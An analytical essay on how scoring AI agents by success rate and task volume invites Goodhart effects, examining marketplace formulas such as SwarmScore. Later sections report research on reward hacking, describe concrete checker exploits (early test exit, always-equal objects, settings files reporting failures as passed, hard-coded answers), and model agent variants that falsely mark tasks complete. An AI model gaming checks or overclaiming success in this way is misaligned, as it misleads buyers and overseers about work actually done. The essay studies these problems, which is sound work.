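# Goodhart effects when AI agents are scored on success rate and task volume

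## Scores for AI agents and the decisions that rest on them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps with limited human direction. People and companies hire agents through online marketplaces, and programs can also hire them to do parts of a larger job. These buyers use scores to choose between agents. Many scores draw on task volume, which is the number of tasks an agent has completed in a period, and success rate, which is the share of its recorded tasks that count as successful. Both figures are proxies, which people measure in place of the quality of the work. The link between a proxy and what it stands for tends to weaken once people use the proxy to select or reward. This is called a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

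*The Agent Trust Score* (Baba, 2026), a product announcement from a marketplace for agents, describes a buyer who wants a market research report and has offers from five agents the buyer has never used. It asks whether the buyer should trust the cheapest or the fastest. If the listing showed only each agent's number of completed tasks and success rate, the buyer might see one agent with 40 tasks and a 92% success rate, another with 4 tasks and 100%, and a third with 3,000 tasks and 85%. The buyer would have to infer from these figures which agent will write a good report, although those tasks may have had nothing to do with market research.

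Marketplaces show success rates and task counts because these figures are easy to collect. A marketplace's payment system already records that a job closed and that money moved, whereas judging a research report requires someone to read it, check its sources and perhaps wait half a year to learn whether the advice was sound. Software can also read a count directly, which matters when the buyer is a program choosing among hundreds of agents without human supervision.

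### What buyers and companies decide with a score

Baba's marketplace lets buyers filter agents by a score from 0 to 100. The announcement suggests a score above 50 for standard tasks, above 80 for critical workflows and above 95 for "enterprise grade" work. For the top tier, the agent's operator (the person or company that runs it and gains when it wins work) must also put down a deposit in digital tokens. If an arbitrator rules against the agent, the marketplace destroys part of the deposit.

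Completion rate, dispute rate and uptime make up 40% of this score. Checks on the developer's identity and code make up 30%, the deposit 20% and the age of the account 10%. If the score is the sum of these parts, as the percentages suggest, an operator can reach 60 points, enough for standard tasks, without earning any for performance.

So a score can determine who gets the next task and how much the operator must deposit to be considered. It can also affect pay, since an operator whose agent is one of the few above 95 has fewer rivals to underbid. A company that runs agents on its own systems may let an agent with a long clean record send payments or change a live database without asking first, and may give a larger computing budget to the agents that finish the most tasks. It may also stop reading most of what they produce, which raises their scores because failures that nobody looks for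 are recorded as successes.

### The case for completion records

The people who argue for completion records over star ratings are mostly vendors with a product to sell. *Agent Reputation Without Ratings*, an undated post from the agent marketplace Dealwork, argues that a star rating reflects the impression a seller left. That may be enough for human sellers, it says, but an agent that writes confident nonsense can please a buyer more than one that gives a correct answer with caveats. The post says research supports this last point but doesn't name any.

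Dealwork holds the buyer's money in escrow until the contract ends, and it records each contract as paid, refunded or cancelled instead of using star ratings. The vendor claims several advantages for this record. A contract either reached a given state or did not, so there is no opinion to dispute. A log that nobody can edit keeps the time of each change and the account that made it. Faking a success is expensive because a buyer has to release real money. Escrow also pushes buyers to describe the job precisely, since vague descriptions lead to disputes, which hurt both sides' records. A program that delegates work can look up any agent's completion and dispute rates before hiring it, without human judgement.

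Dealwork gives the example of an agent with 40 contracts, 92% of them paid, and no disputes, and considers this better evidence than four contracts and five stars. It is surely right about sample size, and the record is also harder to edit than a review page. But a paid contract shows only that money changed hands. Payment goes out when the buyer approves the work, or automatically if the buyer does nothing before the review window closes, so a report full of invented figures counts as a success if the buyer never checks them. The rate also doesn't show why the other 8% of contracts fell through. They were presumably cancelled, since a refund on Dealwork always follows a dispute and this agent had none.

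### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's observation came from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called Britain's experience with the system it adopted in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law (2018)*, a first-person account of the remark, describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

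The social psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view through the evaluation of social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposed that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will come under "corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In his view, the indicator becomes a less reliable measure, and the work it measures also gets worse.

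Campbell's examples include both success rate and task volume, the two figures that buyers now use for agents. Some police departments were judged by clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise this success rate by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. Citing the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell also reports that burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. An employment office that rated its staff by task volume, the number of cases they handled, got quick, ineffective interviews.

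Campbell's evidence is, as he said, "predominantly anecdotal". Perhaps his most useful example compares vote counts with census figures in Chicago. People trusted the census more, even though it had very few precautions and the vote counts had elaborate ones, and Campbell thought they were right. People had long tried to corrupt the votes because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had hardly been used for political decisions until recently.

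The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, connects the sentence with examination performance. Hoskin had already generalised the idea in this way a year earlier, in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), writing that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

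Campbell's version suits agents better than Strathern's because it treats the problem as a matter of degree, while Strathern's sentence implies that a measure is either good or useless. A 92% success rate on a site may be quite informative when nothing depends on it, but it deserves more suspicion when a large contract does.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and admits whatever scores above some threshold on M. A marketplace filter that hides every agent scoring below 80 selects agents in this way.

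In the regressional Goodhart effect, M is G plus random noise. Selecting for a high M favors agents with lucky noise as well as those with high G, so the chosen agents will on average be worse than they look. Suppose a hundred agents all have a true success rate of 80%, and each has done forty tasks of equal difficulty. There is about a 94% chance that at least one of them shows 37 or more successes, a rate of at least 92.5%. That is about the record in Dealwork's illustration. A buyer who hires the top-scoring agent should expect 32 successes from its next forty tasks, the same as from any other.

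*Embedded Agency (2019)*, an overview of theoretical problems about agents, treats this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives a correction. When G and the noise are both normally distributed and the noise has mean zero, the best estimate of an agent's G is the average across agents plus a fraction of the difference between its M and that average. The fraction is the variance of G divided by the combined variance of G and the noise. With many tasks per agent, the noise is small and the fraction is close to one. In the example above, the agents do not differ in G, so the fraction is zero and the buyer should ignore the ranking.

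The harm from noise depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment (2024)* analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the result is much worse, and a higher M goes with a lower G among the top values of M. This is a reason to worry more about task volume than about success rate. Success rate is capped at 100%, but volume has no upper limit, so an agent that answers one trivial request a million times can have a count far out of proportion to the value of its work. This concern about volume is an inference from the mathematics, not a measurement of real agents.

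In the *extremal* form, the relationship between M and G may hold over the ordinary range and fail beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge in winds stronger than it was designed for. In a hypothetical marketplace for agents, success rates between 70% and 95% might track skill fairly well, but an agent with a 99.9% rate might only convert files from one format to another. That rate is not evidence that it can write a research report. A program that always hires the agent with the highest rate would still assign it the report.

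*Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change comes suddenly. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They discuss training general-purpose AI, which involves far stronger optimisation than a buyer picking from a list, so their argument applies only partly to scoring.

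In the *causal* variant, the regulator acts on the system and that action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose a marketplace notices that agents with many paid contracts also do good work. To get more paid contracts, it shortens the review window from seven days to one. More buyers miss the deadline, more payments go out automatically, and every agent's success rate rises while the work stays the same. A correlation produced by a common cause can mislead in a related way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization (2022)*, a study of models that learn to score other models' answers, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

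The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, needs a second party with its own goals. For example, an operator could open another account, pose as a buyer, post easy jobs and pay its own agent to do them. Dealwork is correct that someone has to release real money, but this operator is paying itself and loses only the marketplace's fee, if there is one. Manheim and Garrabrant call such incentive problems cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The manipulator could also be the AI system itself. The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the adversarial label only for that case. It sets the case aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, but warns that later models might be capable of them.

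### Honest divergence and gaming

In these examples, only the operator with two accounts set out to deceive anyone. The agent with 37 successes was lucky, the file converter does what its operator advertises, and the marketplace may have shortened its review window to pay operators sooner. In these last three cases, score and quality diverged even though nobody gamed the score. Gaming a score means raising it, in order to benefit from the higher number, by means that do not improve the quality or value of the work.

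The taxonomy draws the line slightly differently. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version, objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. The first objection has some merit. Goodhart was describing what happened after banks adopted their targets, whereas a lucky agent at the top of a list would mislead the first buyer to look at it. Gaming, unlike luck, requires someone to respond to the score, so it should grow as more comes to depend on the score, which is Campbell's point about votes and the census.

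How a suspicious buyer should check a score depends on what might have inflated it. A longer record helps to rule out luck, since the hundred identical agents would all score close to 80% over 4,000 tasks. Comparing agents only on similar jobs helps in the case of the file converter. Neither step does much about an operator who buys its own agent's services, because a longer record of invented jobs only looks more convincing. The marketplace may not help the buyer much either. *Goodhart's law* notes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that people are meeting it, and may not act on manipulation they notice so that they can claim a success. A marketplace that advertises its agents' completion rates has the same incentive.

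## How a score built from success rate and volume works

Suppose that 1,000 agents each succeed at 80% of the tasks they attempt. The chance that a given agent completes its first 20 tasks without a failure is 0.8 to the power 20, or 0.0115, so about 11 or 12 agents will have perfect records after 20 tasks. A buyer who sorts the agents by success rate will see these first.

Adding some better agents to the list doesn't help this buyer much. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of succeeding on all 20 tasks, so if 20 such agents joined the thousand, about 7 of them would have perfect records too. A buyer who picked at random among the perfect records would still get an 80% agent more often than not.

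Many real records are shorter than this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines registries that follow ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on a blockchain and collecting reviewers' feedback about them. On Base, the largest of the three blockchains in the study, 28,592 rated agents had 122,798 feedback records, or about four each. Feedback records are not the same as tasks, but 41% of agents with a true success rate of 80% would succeed at all of their first four tasks. A single record can also change a score considerably. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues, who found that one top-valued record raised the median rated agent's score above 90 on every blockchain they measured.

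Volume weighting is an attempt to fix this. The score gives a success rate less credit when few tasks stand behind it.

### SwarmScore V1

SwarmScore is a useful example because its whole formula is public. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) sets out the formula for SwarmSync.AI, a marketplace for agents. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. SwarmScore is not an IETF standard, though Stone, who submitted the draft as an individual, calls it an "open standard".

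The score runs from 0 to 1,000 and uses four counts from the last 90 days. Two are the number of browser sessions and the number of those sessions marked as verified. In a browser session, an agent carries out a task on the web through Conduit, SwarmSync's system for recording what agents do in a browser. The other two are the number of paid transactions in which the agent was the seller and the number of those that settled successfully.

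Each pair of counts gives a success rate. The formula multiplies the rate by a volume factor, which rises in a straight line from 0 and stops at 1 once the agent has 100 sessions or 50 transactions. Sessions can earn up to 400 points and transactions up to 600, with each result rounded down:

- Session points = success rate × (sessions ÷ 100, at most 1) × 400
- Transaction points = success rate × (transactions ÷ 50, at most 1) × 600

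Stone's sample certificate describes an agent with 76 verified sessions out of 80 and 38 settled transactions out of 40. Both success rates are 95% and both volume factors are 0.8, so the agent should get 304 points for sessions and 456 for transactions, or 760 in all. The certificate gives a total of 759 because it lists the transaction points as 455 in one field and 456 in another. This is probably a rounding error, which Stone warns implementers about.

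An agent's score and its session and transaction counts determine its tier. The Standard tier requires 700 points, 50 sessions and 25 transactions, and Stone calls an agent in this tier a "proven performer". The Elite tier requires 850 points, 100 sessions and 50 transactions, and gives access to premium features. All other agents are in the None tier, which means "Unproven, unreliable, or new".

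The minimum counts for Standard matter less than they seem to. An agent with exactly 50 sessions and 25 transactions can get at most 500 points, even if it never fails. At full volume, a success rate of 70% on both sides gives 700 points and 85% gives 850, so an agent can rank as a proven performer while failing 30% of the time, or as elite while failing 15% of the time.

This deals with the lucky agents in the opening example. An agent with 20 perfect sessions and 20 perfect transactions gets 320 points, while one that succeeds 80% of the time over 100 sessions and 50 transactions gets 800. But an excellent newcomer with the same short record also gets 320. The Bayesian correction for noise would pull a short record towards the average for all agents, whereas SwarmScore pulls it towards zero. Remno's *Trust Scoring* describes another score, which starts new agents at 50 out of 100.

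Luck still matters near the boundary between tiers. Of 1,000 agents with a true success rate of 80%, roughly 90 would have at least 850 points after exactly 100 sessions and 50 transactions, assuming each result is independent. SwarmScore would place those agents in the Elite tier until their results returned to normal.

### The escrow rule

Escrow is money that a third party holds until the seller has delivered. SwarmScore lets the marketplace hold a smaller share of the payment when the agent selling the work has a higher score. The share is 1 − (score / 1,250), with a minimum of 25%. The marketplace holds the full payment for an agent with no points and 44% for one with 700 points. On a $1,000 job, it would hold $440 of the second agent's payment, and the agent could use the other $560 immediately. For an agent with 938 points or more, it would hold $250.

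Stone aims to reward reputation with faster cash flow. Until an agent reaches 50 transactions, each settled one adds 12 points, which raises its advance on every later $1,000 job by $9.60. The buyer bears the risk, because if an agent with 700 points takes its $560 advance on such a job and delivers nothing, the marketplace has only $440 to return. Stone refers disputes to the payment protocol's ordinary procedure and doesn't explain how the buyer would recover the rest.

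The rule also doesn't depend on the tiers. An agent with 50 settled transactions out of 50 and no browser sessions has 600 points and belongs to the None tier, but it would still receive $480 of a $1,000 payment in advance. It could have earned all 600 points on very small jobs, because the formula doesn't include price.

### What the formula rewards

Below 100 sessions, the number of attempts cancels out of the score. If an agent has *s* verified sessions out of *n*, its success rate is *s/n* and its volume factor is *n*/100. Their product is *s*/100, and multiplying by 400 gives 4*s*. Each verified session therefore adds 4 points, and a failed one doesn't change the score. The number of attempts also cancels out below 50 transactions, where each settled transaction adds 12 points regardless of what happened in the others.

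| Sessions in 90 days | Verified | Success rate | Session points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 100% | 160 |
| 99 | 41 | 41% | 164 |
| 80 | 76 | 95% | 304 |
| 100 | 76 | 76% | 304 |
| 100 | 95 | 95% | 380 |
| 3,000 | 2,850 | 95% | 380 |

Stone presents volume scaling as a way to rank an agent with a long, good record above one with a single lucky success. Volume scaling does this, but it also ranks an agent that failed in more than half of its 99 sessions above one that succeeded in all of its 40. An agent with 76 successes in 80 attempts gets the same 304 points as one with 76 in 100, although the first failed 4 times and the second 24 times.

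Failures can even move an agent into a higher tier, because failed sessions count towards the minimum a tier requires. An agent with 90 verified sessions out of 90 and 50 settled transactions out of 50 has 960 points but stays in the Standard tier because Elite requires 100 sessions. If it fails its next ten sessions, its success rate falls to 90% but its volume factor rises to 1, so its score is still 960. It now has 100 sessions and moves up to Elite.

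From 100 sessions on, the volume factor stays at 1, so only changes in the success rate affect the score. If an agent has succeeded in *s* of *n* sessions and has a chance *p* of succeeding in the next, its expected success rate afterwards is (*s* + *p*)/(*n* + 1). Another session therefore raises the expected score only if *p* is higher than the current success rate, *s/n*.

For an agent with 95 successes in 100 sessions, one more success adds about 0.2 points, which disappears when the formula rounds down, while one more failure subtracts 4 points. Suppose a buyer offers a hard job with a 30% chance of success. Taking the job would raise the score of an agent with only 60 sessions by 1.2 points on average, with no risk of lowering it. The same job would lower the score of the agent with 95 successes in 100 sessions by about 2.6 points on average, before rounding.

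An operator trying to maximize the score would thus accept almost any job at first and then, at the cap, turn down jobs the agent might fail. However, early failures lower the success rate once the agent passes 100 sessions, until they are more than 90 days old. An operator who expects to pass the cap soon therefore has some reason to be careful from the start, but one whose agent does 60 or 70 sessions every 90 days does not.

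The cap prevents an extreme task count from dominating the score. To stay at the cap, an agent needs to average about eight sessions and four transactions a week, but it does not have to spread them out. It could do all 100 sessions in one day and keep the full volume factor for most of the next three months.

The formula also leaves out what kind of work the agent did. *AgentReputation* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who needs a security audit. One agent has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests, but only 10 security tasks. A newer agent has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 expert-checked security audits at 85%. A system that reduces each agent to one number will probably choose the debugger. If all these tasks were browser sessions, SwarmScore would give the debugger at least 360 session points and the auditor about 278. The buyer would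 probably do better with the auditor, which has done three times as many security tasks and had each one checked more strictly.

### Manipulations and limitations in the draft

Stone lists four known ways to manipulate the score. Operators can inflate volume with low-value transactions, choose easy tasks to raise the success rate, back-date transactions, or trade with buyer accounts they control. The draft refers readers to Section 15 for a full treatment, but that section contains only one sentence, on an unrelated administrative matter. It also refers them to Section 11.3, which does not exist, for the appeals process.

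The draft requires marketplaces to audit session verification and payment settlement, and to keep transaction logs that nobody can change afterwards. These logs make back-dating harder, but they do much less to prevent the other three methods, because the log may be accurate even when an agent uses them.

Stone (2026) argued in a mailing list message that a score based on verified records is structurally harder to game than one based on other agents' opinions, because nobody can forge a session record without breaking the cryptographic chain that links the entries. This is a good argument that records are hard to forge, but an operator who games the score by buying easy work from its own agent doesn't need to forge anything, because the sessions happened and the payments settled.

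Paola Di Maio, a member of the same mailing list, had raised the problem of agents running up their session counts. Stone (2026) replied that SwarmScore requires sustained high-volume performance in both browser tasks and payments, not just a high session count. No agent can reach the Standard tier on sessions alone, but "sustained" is harder to defend because an agent can do the work in a day. The requirement also makes running up sessions more expensive but no easier to detect.

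Stone acknowledges that the score covers only past transactions and does not measure honesty, breadth of skill, safety, availability, goal alignment or reliability beyond 90 days. Stone advises operators to use it as one signal among several, particularly when the stakes are high. Contrary to this advice, the escrow rule sets the buyer's protection from the score alone, even on the largest jobs.

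### The revised draft and its use

Internet-Drafts expire after six months. The March draft was due to expire in September 2026, on the 18th according to its header and on the 2nd according to its text. On 4 September Stone issued a revision that leaves the formula, the tiers and the escrow rule unchanged. The revision still refers readers to Section 15 for the treatment of gaming, which is still missing from that section.

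The main change in the revision is that anyone can check the marketplace's signature on a certificate with a public key. The March version used one secret key both to sign certificates and to check them, so anyone who could check a certificate could also forge one. In both versions, Stone expects typical marketplaces to check only the signature. A buyer can then confirm that the number is genuine but learns nothing about the work behind it.

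*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026), a companion proposal, describes a second version of the score. It reduces sessions and transactions to 300 points each and adds 100 points for safety, which the marketplace would measure with test prompts that try to provoke harmful behaviour. The other 300 points go to multi-step work and a verifiable identity. For sessions and transactions, the proposal still multiplies success rate by the volume factor, so below the caps failures would still not lower the score in these two parts. This version would be introduced in phases, after a legal review and a check of the test prompts for bias.

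SwarmScore doesn't appear to be in use outside SwarmSync. Stone (2026) proposed it to a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, but that doesn't show that anyone adopted it. Drio's *SwarmSync.AI MCP server*, a directory entry from April 2026, lists a tool for looking up the trust score of any agent on SwarmSync's own marketplace. Stone also presented the company on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new software. That page, *SwarmSync*, showed two followers and no reviews, which is weaker evidence that SwarmScore isn't used elsewhere.

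Stone conceded to Di Maio that it was fair to be concerned about a single vendor writing the standard, and intended to propose a neutral steward before the drafts moved past their first version. The September revision includes a promise to hand the safety prompts to a community body, but no similar promise about the formula.

### A score that subtracts for failures

Other marketplaces combine success and volume differently. AbbaBaba, the marketplace that announced a score with four weighted parts in January in *The Agent Trust Score*, had documented a much simpler one by late February. Under its *Agent Trust Score* (2026), an agent starts at 0, gains 1 point for each job it completes, and loses 3 points for each dispute it loses and 5 for each job it abandons. Agents with fewer than 10 points can take jobs of up to $10. The limit rises with the score, and agents with 100 points or more can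 take jobs of any size.

AbbaBaba counts failures against an agent from its first job. SwarmScore gives 304 session points both to an agent with 76 successes in 80 attempts and to one with 76 in 100. If every failure ended in a lost dispute, AbbaBaba would give the first agent 64 points and let it take jobs worth up to $1,000, while the second would have 4 points and a limit of $10.

With a penalty of 3 points, a job raises an agent's expected score if the chance of success is above 75%, whatever the agent's record. A job with an 85% chance of success would therefore raise the expected score of an agent with a 95% success rate, whereas under SwarmScore it would lower that score once the agent is past the cap.

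AbbaBaba's score has no upper limit, and its published rules do not remove old points. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its jobs and loses a dispute over every failure gains 0.2 points per job on average. After about 500 jobs it will have 100 points and can take work of any value, although it still fails one job in five. With SwarmScore, the same agent would stay at around 800 points no matter how many jobs it did.

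## How pressure from a score reaches an agent

An operator who reads SwarmScore's formula can work out that, below the cap, failures don't lower the score. The agent usually doesn't know this. It has no money of its own and doesn't get tired, so it has no obvious reason to work differently because of its score.

A score can still change what agents do in four ways. Developers can train a model on measured success. Operators can keep and copy the agents that score well. Someone can tell an agent its score or what depends on it. An operator can also game the score on the agent's behalf. Economists had a theory of how such pressure affects people well before anyone scored software agents.

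### Paying for the part of a job that an employer can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe a worker who divides effort between several tasks, or several aspects of one task. The employer can pay only for what it can measure. In the main version of their model, spending more time on one task makes it harder to spend time on the others, so a higher reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples is the piece rate, a payment for each item produced. If the employer can count the items but can't easily judge their quality, workers may produce more items of lower quality.

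The model also shows how much the employer should offer for the measured task. When the measurement is accurate, the best rate is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort.

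Suppose an extra hour of writing reports is worth $50 to an employer and an extra hour of checking facts is worth $80. If the worker drops half an hour of checking for each extra hour of writing, the employer should pay $10 for the extra hour, not $50. If the worker drops 40 minutes, the extra hour of writing loses the employer about $3. The worker could avoid a penalty on volume by handing in fewer reports, so the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and nothing for volume, even though the reports are valuable and easy to count.

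Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that people will do some work without a bonus, since otherwise a fixed wage would buy nothing. The second is that effort on the measured task does not make the unmeasured one easier. If it does, rewarding the measured task increases effort on both, and the result reverses. Their supporting evidence is mostly about contracts. For example, they cite research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure and to use independent representatives elsewhere. This fits the theory but does not show where the salespeople's effort went.

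### A proof about limited evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. Reward hacking is the machine-learning term for earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Wang and Huang assume that the quality of a task has at least two dimensions, that the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has, that the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that the agent has a limited budget, such as computing time. The agent then divides its effort as if it gave each dimension one of these weights:

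- Measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w
- Unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

The weight *w* is how much the designer values the dimension, and *r* is the reward the evaluation attaches to it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goals, drives the agent. Wang and Huang claim only that a program's behaviour fits these weights, not that the program computes them. They propose estimating λ by comparing what the agent does with and without evaluation.

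Their first proposition is that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than the designer would want, and that the result is worth less to the designer. The proof assumes that the ideal allocation includes some effort on every dimension. If the designer would want all the effort on the measured dimensions, this problem doesn't arise.

The proposition doesn't give the size of the loss. For example, a coding agent might have 100 units of effort to divide between passing tests and keeping the code easy to maintain. The designer values both equally, quality in each grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only the tests, with *r* and *w* both equal to 1. The ideal split is 50 to 50. With λ at 0.5, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 and the designer loses about 5% of the attainable value. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23%.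 Some loss is inevitable under these assumptions, but a designer could easily accept 5%.

The second proposition, about agents with many tools, adds a fifth assumption, that pairs of tools that interact create further dimensions of quality, such as whether the agent passes the right search result to its calculator. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A company that can afford five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage falls towards zero as tools are added unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of their number.

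Wang and Huang's first proposition shows that a distortion exists, but not that it grows as coverage shrinks, so it doesn't support their conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without limit. Suppose the coding example had 100 equally valued dimensions instead of two, with λ at 0.5. The designer would lose about 5% of the attainable value by measuring 50 of them, but only about 0.5% by measuring one, because the agent would then spend nearly all its effort as the designer wished. Low coverage does more harm when the few measured dimensions carry very large rewards, as may well be the case in a marketplace where getting work depends on two numbers.

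They also argue that one overall judgement of the agent's work could not solve the problem, because a single number covers a single dimension. In their own equations, however, a single score that weighted every dimension as the designer does would lead to the ideal allocation. How many numbers a score contains matters less than which aspects of the work can change it. In practice, nobody has a checker that responds correctly to all of those aspects.

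Wang and Huang leave two further claims as conjectures. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent will start working to make its work harder to evaluate. They call this the Campbell regime, in contrast to a Goodhart regime in which the agent takes the evaluation as given. The second is that a more capable agent may then be worth less to its designer than a weaker one. They haven't completed the proofs, and the paper contains no experiments, though it suggests giving the same AI model more tools to see whether quality falls on the dimensions that nobody evaluates.

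### Training on measured success

The assumption that behaviour responds to evaluation is easiest to defend for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a checker assigns a reward to each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that actions which led to a reward become more likely, whether or not the model wants anything.

In software work, the training reward is often the same test result that a success rate counts. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers widely regard a test suite's pass or fail result as the most reliable reward for such tasks. To build one of these tasks, developers undo a real correction to a program and ask the model to fix the fault. They first confirm that the tests fail on the faulty version and pass on the corrected one. This catches tests that don't work at all, but a bad solution can still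 pass, and training then reinforces the behavior that produced it.

According to Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* showed that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can bring out reward hacking in a model that already knows how the test environment works. The Anthropic researchers also observed misaligned reasoning behind final answers that looked safe. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, cites the study as evidence that reward hacking learned in one environment can generalise to broader misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour well outside the tasks where the model learned to cheat. If so, a developer who trains a model on a weak checker may get this broader misalignment as well as an inflated success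 rate.

Hu and colleagues built on the Anthropic design with four smaller models with public weights. They trained each one for 500 steps on difficult programming problems, using a checker with three known weaknesses. A program could stop the test run before it recorded any failures, return an object that counts as equal to every expected answer, or add a settings file that reports failed tests as passed. They also ran a stricter checker that blocked all three tricks, but used it only to measure what the models had really achieved, not to set the reward.

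In one version of the experiment, the models' instructions described the tricks. During training, the pass rate on the weak checker rose for all four models, while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Telling the models not to use the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. In another version, the models learned about the test environment from synthetic documents before training, and the instructions didn't mention cheating. The gap between the two pass rates appeared again in all four models. Even some of the strict passes were false successes, because two models had written the expected answers for particular tests into their programs.

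These experiments show that training can teach a model to routinely exploit a flaw in a checker. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because Hu and colleagues made sure the models knew about the tricks and chose problems the models found hard. When a model rarely solves problems honestly, it earns most of its rewards by cheating, so training mostly reinforces cheating.

A marketplace's success rate affects a model's training only if a developer uses the marketplace's records as training data, or trains the model against a similar checker in the hope of a better score.

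### Copying the agents that score well

Selection requires no training. An operator might run many variants of an agent that differ in their instructions, tools or underlying models, then drop those with low scores and copy those with high ones.

Suppose 99% of an operator's agents complete 80% of their tasks and report this accurately. The other 1% complete 70% but falsely mark another 20% as done, so they score 90%. Each round, the operator replaces all the agents with new copies, copying each old agent in proportion to its score. The ratio of overclaiming agents to accurate ones grows by a factor of 90/80, or 1.125, every round.

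| Round | Share of agents that overclaim | Average recorded success | Average real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80.1% | 79.9% |
| 20 | 10% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 53% | 85.3% | 74.7% |
| 60 | 92% | 89.2% | 70.8% |

Nobody in this example intends to deceive anyone. The variant could have come from a badly worded instruction about when to mark a task as finished, and the operator sees only a steady improvement. Real success falls by less than one percentage point over the first 20 rounds, so there is little to notice in that period.

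The variant spreads faster when its advantage is larger. If it scored 81% instead of 90%, it would need about 370 rounds to make up half the agents, compared with 39 here. It would reach half sooner if the operator copied only the top scorers. The calculation also leaves out luck, which could eliminate a rare variant in the early rounds if the operator has only a few hundred agents and each has a short record.

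Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost*, show that selecting on a score can change an agent without changing its underlying model. They repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulation and kept the versions that did better. On 134 tasks not used in the search, the success rate rose by 9.7 percentage points to 75.4%. The same method had no effect on a simulated shopping task. They warn that a rising score in such a search can come from gaming, which is why they tested on separate tasks. The gain on household tasks appears to be real, so selecting on a score can also improve an agent in the way its operator intended.

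Programs that assign work can apply selection pressure too. Hu and colleagues had several AI models act as orchestrators, which assign tasks to other agents. For each task, the orchestrator chose among four coding agents, one of which had learned to cheat on the weak checker. The orchestrator was told to get tasks solved correctly at low cost, and it could see the agents' earlier programs and how often these had passed. For comparison, the researchers replaced the cheating agent with the same model from before the reinforcement learning. Several orchestrators gave more work to the cheating agent than to this replacement, although they could have found the tricks by reading the cheating agent's code.

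Cheating can also spread when agents imitate work that has passed. In another of their experiments, an agent saw *k* programs that had passed the weak checker before it wrote its own, and its passing programs then became examples for the next agent. While cheating is still rare, Hu and colleagues find that its share among passing programs changes at each step by a factor of

R = kθ / u

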